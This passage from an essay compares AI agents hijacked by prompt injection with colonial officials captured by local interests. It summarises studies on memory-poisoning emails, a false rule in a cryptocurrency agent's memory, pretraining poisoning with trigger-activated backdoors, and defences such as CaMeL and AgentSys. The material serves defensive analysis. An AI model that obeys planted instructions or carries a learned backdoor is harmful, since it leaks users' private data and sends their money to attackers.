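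| Searchable pieces of old conversations | 85% | 80% |
| The most recent conversation history | 100% | 60% |

The rates did not fall steadily as the number of harmless sessions grew. They depended on what those sessions contained, and for two kinds of memory they also changed a lot when the sessions were reordered. The row for an assistant that kept no memory is the best evidence that a reset works, because the attack almost disappeared there.

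These figures overstate the danger from an average hostile email. Das and colleagues used software to improve each email over up to 40 rounds, and the attacker knew how the assistant's memory worked. When they tried emails written for GPT-5-mini on the larger GPT-5, the success rate ranged from zero to 70%, depending on the type of memory.

Recovering such an agent means finding the bad entry in its memory. If the memory is a plain list of facts, the user can read it and delete the one that looks wrong. Das and colleagues point out that the searchable kinds of memory give the user nothing to inspect. The safe course may be to erase everything, including preferences and plans the user wanted the assistant to keep. Without any memory, the assistant on Gemini completed 18% of a set of ordinary tasks on average, compared with 74% to 99% when it had one.

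Several people may also share an agent's memory. *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, by d'Oleire Uquillas, summarises a Princeton study of agents that manage cryptocurrency. An attacker's message left a false rule in an agent's memory, and when another user later asked for an ordinary transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker. Even the strongest models followed such false memories more than half the time. Starting a new session would not have protected the second user, because the rule was stored in the agent's memory rather than in the session.

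Saved files and tool settings can have the same effect. A restart would not have removed the link to the constitution from Ash's memory, or restored the list of skills that the Cincinnati laboratory's agent had overwritten. In the Cline incident, a clean release could not by itself remove the separate program that the altered release had installed. Recovering an agent requires checking everything it reads when it starts.

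### Poisoned training data

Resetting an agent doesn't help if the harmful behaviour is in the model's weights. Much of the training text comes from the public web, where an outsider can publish documents meant to teach a model a hidden response to a particular trigger. This is more like bribing a clerk before he sails than winning over a Resident at court, because it happens before the agent starts work. If the model learns the response, every copy of it will have it too.

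*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents teaching the model to write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents did not work. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The result challenges researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

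Gibberish is easy to measure and does little harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data, and that the models tested were much smaller than leading ones. Getting the documents into the training text is also harder than publishing them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker would have to post comments on 100,000 to a million web pages for 250 to get through the developers' filters. The paper considers this feasible with automated commenting.

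Later experiments also qualify the idea that the number of poisoned examples needed is constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studied fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model, by teaching models to answer a user called Michael in German. One model learned to do this from 500 poisoned examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. Developers can't count on clean examples to dilute the poison, because adding them could strengthen the effect, although too many weakened it when there were few poisoned ones.

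In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors that do more than produce gibberish. They trained three small models from scratch on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that operates a computer. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned and the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request could contain, the largest agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Larger models were more vulnerable in every set-up.

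That 0.1% is about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as much poisoned text as in the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the earlier study. The largest model still sometimes ran the command at that level.

The two studies give different impressions of whether clean training can repair a model. Souly and colleagues found that more clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. In Hu and colleagues' agents, the 92.7% was almost the same as the 92.0% measured after the first clean stage. The studies used different poison and different clean training, so either result may be specific to its set-up. The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer might not know that they needed repair. The surest remedy is to go back to a model trained without the poisoned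 text, if the developer can identify that text.

### Sending a fresh copy back

Even after a perfect reset, an agent can be captured again if it returns to the same poisoned page. Suppose the bookkeeper from the earlier example finds that her agent has given the stationery supplier preferred status. She corrects the record, closes the session and starts a new one to finish the summary. The new session reads the same twelfth invoice and is as likely to obey it as the first was, because closing the first session erased any sign that something had gone wrong.

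If a page has captured one copy of an agent, the risk to a second copy that reads it is usually much higher than the average attack success rate. Suppose that two out of 100 hostile pages each capture a certain model 90% of the time, and the other 98 never do. An agent that opens one of the 100 at random has a 1.8% chance of being captured. But a page that has already captured one copy must be one of the two, so the next copy to read it has a 90% chance of being captured.

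Das and colleagues came close to testing this. They prepared one email for each sensitive subject and kind of memory, then tried each email on fresh assistants with different users and conversations. When Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its recent history, the emails worked every time in the main test. Recapture may also explain the 5% for the assistant that kept nothing, since the hostile email could still have been in the inbox, but the researchers do not say.

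The user therefore has to deal with the source before restarting the agent. The bookkeeper can take the invoice out of the folder. If the source is a stranger's web page, she can only stop her own agents from opening it, and other firms' agents will keep reading it. A new Resident at Hyderabad faced a court similar to his predecessor's, but he could at least read the old letters and ask why the last man had left.

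### Acts that stay done

An edited file is the easiest damage to undo if someone kept the earlier version. Restoring one backup can reverse thousands of changes, so repairing the 2,880 altered records in the last section's example might take less work than reversing a single payment. A bank may be able to stop or recover a payment if the user reports it quickly, but a cryptocurrency transfer like those in the Princeton study generally can't be reversed unless the recipient agrees.

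Leaked data is worse, because nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. The user can make some of it useless by changing a password or cancelling a card. But the test messages in Das and colleagues' study included medical conditions, debts and the details of a court case, which their owner could not change. Resetting Ash a minute after it sent out its owner's email records would not have retrieved them.

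Colonial acts varied in the same way. The directors could cancel a contract or order the return of a province, as they did with Tanjore, but they could not give back the harvests its creditors had already taken or restore Pigot to his post.

Even reversible acts are harder to undo when they are discovered late. If the agent changed the stationer's status in January and the bookkeeper notices in March, restoring the January backup would also erase two months of genuine corrections. She would do better to find the bad change in the log and reverse it by hand. She would then have to check which orders the firm had placed with the stationer since January, and whether it had paid for them.

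## Which safeguards against local capture worked, and what did they cost?

Attempts to undo local capture came late and often failed, so the Spanish crown and the East India Company tried to stop officials from forming local attachments. Firms that use AI agents have even more reason to act early, because an agent can leak a file seconds after reading a page that contains malicious instructions.

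### Bans on marriage and property

The Spanish crown's bans on local marriage and property were part of a longer list of rules for audiencia judges. According to *Building Loyalty through Personal Connections* (Salgado 2022), a judge also could not run a business in his district or serve in the district where he was born, and the marriage ban also covered his children. He could not be a godfather or best man either, because these roles turned a friendship into a kind of kinship.

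No rule covered ordinary friendship, and judges found ways around the rules that did exist. They argued about whether the marriage ban covered women who were born in the district, grew up there, or merely lived there. Some bought exemptions, and others broke the rules and paid a fine. For a judge with money, the ban worked rather like a tax, and a rich family that wanted him as a son-in-law could have paid it for him.

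The bans applied throughout the period Salgado studied, 1708 to 1808, so he could not compare judges who faced them with judges who did not. To test whether the crown had reason to worry about local ties, he counted the judges' known American-born friends and allies in eight audiencias with usable tax records. He identified these ties from job references, godparenthood and the jobs people found for one another. Each additional friend or ally was associated with 3.7% to 4.6% less revenue. The pattern held when he accounted for how many judges were American-born or had bought their posts.

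This is only a correlation. Weak government in a district could have let local friendships grow and tax collection slip. Most friendships also left no record, so one recorded friend may stand for several, and the figure probably overstates the effect of a single friendship.

### Friends in Madrid

The crown also benefited from judges' personal ties to members of the Council of the Indies, which countered their local ties. The Council governed the American empire under the king and proposed candidates for promotion. Salgado inferred that a judge and a councillor probably knew each other if they had sat on the same audiencia, studied together or practised law before the same court. He then compared each judge's prospects before and after such a councillor joined or left the Council. For example, three judges at Quito lost a contact on the Council when Lorenzo Hernández de Alba died of a stroke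 in 1806.

A judge's chance of promotion within four years was 20.5% on average, and each additional contact raised it by 3.3 percentage points. Attending the same university as a councillor but at a different time made no difference, so personal acquaintance seems to have mattered more than a similar education.

District revenue was also about 4.7% higher in the five years after a councillor with contacts on its audiencia took his seat, and lower by a similar amount after such a councillor left. That result is only marginally significant. Salgado attributes the pattern to loyalty, but judges may also have worked harder when someone who could promote them was in office.

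Men who bought their seats had fewer contacts on the Council, and Salgado estimates that each sale therefore cost the crown about 14,700 pesos in revenue over a typical judge's eighteen years in post. The average price was 12,700 pesos, but the crown received it at once. At 5% interest, the lost revenue would have been worth only about 9,500 pesos on the day of the sale, so a king with a war to pay for might reasonably have sold. The estimate excludes any bribes the buyer took to recover his money, which would make the sale a worse bargain.

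American-born judges suffered most from this system. The law kept them from serving at home unless they could buy an exemption, and Spanish-born judges had on average 2.3 times as many contacts on the Council to help them get posts elsewhere. In 1810 American representatives in the Spanish parliament demanded half of all posts for people born in the Americas. Some historians think the shortage of posts for American-born people was a major cause of the wars of independence, which would mean that a policy protecting a few per cent of the crown's revenue contributed to the loss of all of it.

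### Cornwallis raises pay

Lord Cornwallis, Governor-General from 1786 to 1793, raised the pay of the East India Company's employees and took away much of their private trade. His code of 1793 divided the service into revenue, judicial and commercial branches, and officials who collected taxes or judged cases could no longer trade for themselves.

An official who did not trade had less need of a banian's capital, and a judge with no cargo of his own had one less reason to favour a merchant. But Cornwallis also weakened a restraint that Hejeebu describes, servants' fear of losing their private trade. The fear of losing a good salary could restrain them too, as long as dismissal was a real danger and the bribes on offer were smaller than the pay.

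There is no reliable count of captured officials before and after 1793, so it is hard to say how well the reform worked. Scandals continued, and the later ones at Benares, Baroda and Hyderabad all involved accusations against Indian clerks, officers or secretaries. Cornwallis had reserved the higher posts for the British, so these men could not earn the salaries meant to keep their superiors honest.

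### Exclusion by descent

The Company also excluded people because of their parents. In April 1791 its directors decided not to appoint any "Son of a Native Indian" to their civil, military or marine service. Anderson (2011), in *The Eurasian Problem In Nineteenth Century India*, found no reason for this in their minutes. She thinks the decision was political, because the directors' newly chosen chairman and deputy were allies of the ministers who had sent Cornwallis to India. Such men may have assumed that anyone with an Indian mother had divided loyalties.

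Cornwallis barred men of mixed descent from the Crown's regiments in India. In a letter from London in 1794, he proposed that the Company's European forces take them only as drummers, fifers and other musicians, and his successor put this into effect the next year. To keep European troops from settling in India, Cornwallis also recommended relieving them frequently and paying military pensions only in Europe.

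Frequently replacing troops is like restarting an AI agent's session, and it has a similar weakness, because the new troops meet the same people and the new session reads the same page. The pension rule has no counterpart for AI agents, because they don't retire.

The exclusion was unjust because it judged people by their descent rather than their conduct. It also targeted the wrong people. Paul Benfield, the creditor who helped to split the Madras council, would have passed the test of descent. James Skinner, a cavalry commander with an Indian mother, had served the Company well enough to earn a grant of land revenue, but the government withdrew the grant because of restrictions on holding land. He spent two years getting permission to exchange his pension for land near Delhi.

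The Company's rule presumed that men of mixed descent would be disloyal, and it helped to put trained soldiers in an opposing army. The Company lost men who had grown up with Indian languages and had relatives on both sides, and some of them went to work for its rivals. By the start of the nineteenth century, the armies of Indian rulers offered men of mixed descent their main chance of a career as officers. When the Company went to war with the Marathas in 1803, it ordered these men to leave Maratha service and threatened to treat those who stayed as traitors. It briefly employed many of them in irregular units, then disbanded many of the units once the danger had passed.

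### Major Watkins and Yusuf Khan

An officer could also get into trouble for being too close to an Indian colleague. The Madras Army told its British officers to stay on good terms with Indian officers and soldiers, partly because it feared mutiny. Major John Watkins of the Fifth Light Cavalry had known Yusuf Khan, a senior Indian sergeant, since Khan was a boy in Watkins's household. Khan told him several times about rumours that their colonel, Edward Lloyd Smythe, had sexually assaulted soldiers.

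A court of inquiry later heard complaints from 22 people. A court martial tried Smythe in 1833, with Watkins as prosecutor, and acquitted him. Smythe then charged Watkins with holding private conversations with Khan, keeping the rumours from Smythe and encouraging Khan to spread them. A court martial found Watkins guilty, and the army dismissed him in 1835. Watkins complained that he was being punished for "attempting to treat a native as a friend".

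That was his own account, and he had reason to present himself as someone who had suffered for a friendship. The newspapers cared more that he had listened to such talk while staying in Smythe's house and had accepted a snuffbox from him. The court may have punished him mainly for betraying a fellow officer, but it still put his duty to Smythe ahead of any confidence he owed to Khan.

Nothing suggests that Khan had turned Watkins against the Company, so this was adaptation at most. Watkins argued that reporting Khan would have ended all trust between Indian soldiers and their officers. Other officers could reasonably have stopped listening to their sergeants, but they would then have heard less about planned mutinies and abusive colonels.

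### Letting facts through but not instructions

Designers of AI agents face a similar difficulty with documents. The bookkeeper's agent in the earlier example needs the amount on the twelfth invoice but not the request hidden beside it. One solution is to have a model read the document and a separate model decide what to do.

In CaMeL, a design from 2025, a planning model receives the user's request and chooses which tools to use, but never reads the outside material. A second model reads the material but cannot use any tools. Software passes structured results between them and checks them against security rules. For the invoices, the plan would be to open the folder, extract the amounts and dates, and write the summary. No step edits a supplier's record, and the stationer's paragraph cannot add such a step because the planning model never reads it. But if an invoice gives the payment date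 only as "see contract", the plan may have no step for finding the contract.

AgentSys, which Wen and colleagues built around short-lived helper agents, is meant to keep more flexibility. Before using a tool, the main agent lists the fields it needs, such as the supplier's name, the amount and the due date. The tool's full output goes to a helper, which fills in the fields without seeing the user's request or the main agent's earlier conversation. The answer reaches the main agent only after software confirms that it is correctly formatted.

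A helper can use further tools, for example to look for the contract. Before it uses a tool that could change something, such as by sending a message or editing a record, another model checks whether the action fits the user's request. This checker sees the request and a list of previous tool calls, but none of the outside text. If it rejects the action, AgentSys removes from the document anything that looks like an instruction and lets the helper try again, up to a fixed number of times.

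Suppose the twelfth invoice does lead a helper to try to edit the stationer's record. The checker should block the edit, because the bookkeeper asked only for a summary. AgentSys then cleans the invoice, and a second attempt returns the amount and date. But the checker is itself a language model and can make mistakes, and it does not review actions that the main agent takes directly. A field for a name can also hold a sentence, so the stationer could try to get an instruction through as part of the company's name.

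### How well did it work?

Wen and colleagues compared AgentSys with other defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in banking, office work, travel and workplace chat. The others included a filter that gives the agent only the tools its task seems to need; Progent, which applies rules to each tool request; and PIGuard, which looks for planted instructions. All the defences used GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model.

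| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Tool filter | 61.5% | 50.7% | 8.3% |
| Progent | 63.4% | 47.0% | 7.2% |
| PIGuard | 43.3% | 16.4% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% |
| AgentSys, separate helpers only | 56.1% | 52.6% | 2.2% |
| AgentSys, complete | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. AgentSys let a few attacks through, with no measurable loss of usefulness. It completed 0.8 percentage points more tasks than the undefended agent, but that is less than one task in 97, so it is weak evidence that isolation makes an agent better at its work.

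Wen and colleagues compared their own design, AgentSys, with CaMeL, which they ran themselves from its published code. CaMeL may do better with a stronger model, because it depends heavily on planning in advance. The undefended agent used about 0.8 million tokens in the test, while AgentSys used 3.3 million and CaMeL used 6.1 million. Defences usually weaken when attackers adapt. When software repeatedly refined attacks against AgentSys, they succeeded 2.1% of the time overall and 6.9% of the time in the banking tasks.

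PIGuard is the closest equivalent to the Company's exclusion by descent, since both reject a whole category because some members might be dangerous. PIGuard stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with it. The Company's rule was unjust in a way that PIGuard is not, because the rule closed careers to thousands of people, while a wrongly rejected invoice may only annoy a supplier.

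### What isolation takes away

Isolation helps only if someone can tell in advance which facts will matter. In one version of the test, Wen and colleagues removed instruction-like text from every document before a helper read it. The attack success rate fell to 0.2%, but the agent completed only 50.9% of ordinary tasks. Users presumably needed some of the deleted text. For example, an invoice might tell the payer to quote a new order number with each payment.

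The fields can also leave out something important. A bookkeeper who asks only for amounts and dates won't learn that a supplier is about to close, even if this is written on the invoice. Wen and colleagues accept that choosing the fields for an open-ended task is hard. Asking for more text would help, but it would also give an attacker more opportunity to influence the agent.

A Resident under similar rules would have spent his days filling in forms for Calcutta about the size of the Nizam's army and the date of the next payment. He would have been difficult to win over, but he could hardly have negotiated the treaty of 1798. The Company needed someone who could tell when a minister was bluffing, and James Kirkpatrick learned to do that by spending time with ministers.

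The Spanish marriage ban differs most from AgentSys in that the crown could not separate an official's contact with local people from his power to act. It had to keep him away from local families, so he lost whatever they could have taught him. A software designer can let one model read everything and give another the power to act. The reading model may still be captured, but it can do much less harm.

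### Training and home ties

Developers also train models to resist injection, using many examples in which a document contains instructions and the model should follow only the user's. Like the crown's preference for judges with friends in Madrid, this training is meant to make the agent favour its principal before it meets anyone else. It also leaves the agent free to read the whole document.

A trained model may still judge a text by its style, as Ye and colleagues found. Wen and colleagues add that a model that gets better at following instructions may also become easier to capture with them. The low attack success rates on the best models of late 2026 suggest that developers can largely overcome these problems, but users still have no guarantee that the next page a model reads won't capture it.

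### Why can't a firm pay its agent to be loyal?

Pay worked as a safeguard because an official could spend it, send it home or lose it. An AI agent has no household or retirement to fund. A firm could write into the agent's instructions that good work would earn a bonus, but that would only be more text in the context window, and an attacker could put the promise of a larger bonus on a page the agent reads.

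Developers do use rewards in training, where a score changes how the model behaves later. These rewards shape the agent's habits before it starts work, but they do not give it a salary that it could lose while working.

Reputation has the same problem. A judge who hoped to move from Quito to Lima had years in which good work could help him and a scandal could ruin him. An agent's session may last ten minutes, and the agent may remember nothing of it in the next one. If a firm stops using a model after a bad incident, the developer loses money and has a reason to improve its product. That may well make later models safer, but the agent reading the page has nothing at stake.

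An agent that strongly wanted a bonus could still follow an injected instruction. Incentives work on someone who knows whose orders he is disobeying, but a captured agent may mistake a stranger's request for its user's. A stronger wish to please the user would then make it obey the stranger more eagerly.

### Permissions and approval

Firms can limit what an AI agent is able to do far more strictly than an empire could limit an official. The directors could forbid a Resident to borrow money or move troops, but he still had his seal, his soldiers and several months before they could object. If an AI agent's only tool reads files, the software will reject every request the model produces to edit a record.

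Attacks still succeeded 7% to 8% of the time against the tool filter and Progent, probably because the powers a task requires are sometimes enough to do harm. An agent that pays suppliers must be able to send money, so an attacker may only need to change the recipient. Somebody also has to set the limits correctly, and Cline's developers left a gap by letting the issue handler share storage with the release job.

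The firm can require a person's approval before an AI agent takes an action that could do serious harm. Spain had something like the reverse, in which an official who thought a royal order unjust or impractical could suspend it and write back with his reasons, under the formula "I obey but I do not comply". Salgado notes that letters from Spain took up to four months to reach Mexico and eight to reach Lima, so a judge in Lima might wait more than a year for a reply. An AI agent can get an answer in seconds if its user is at her desk.

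The main drawback of human approval is the attention it requires. Someone who gets forty requests an hour will soon approve them without reading them. AgentSys reduces the number of automatic checks by separating tools that only read from tools that change something, and treating doubtful ones as risky. A firm could decide which actions need human approval in the same way, perhaps with a spending limit below which the agent need not ask. Each request should show the exact recipient and amount, taken directly from the payment software, because a captured agent might describe a payment to a stranger as a stationery bill.
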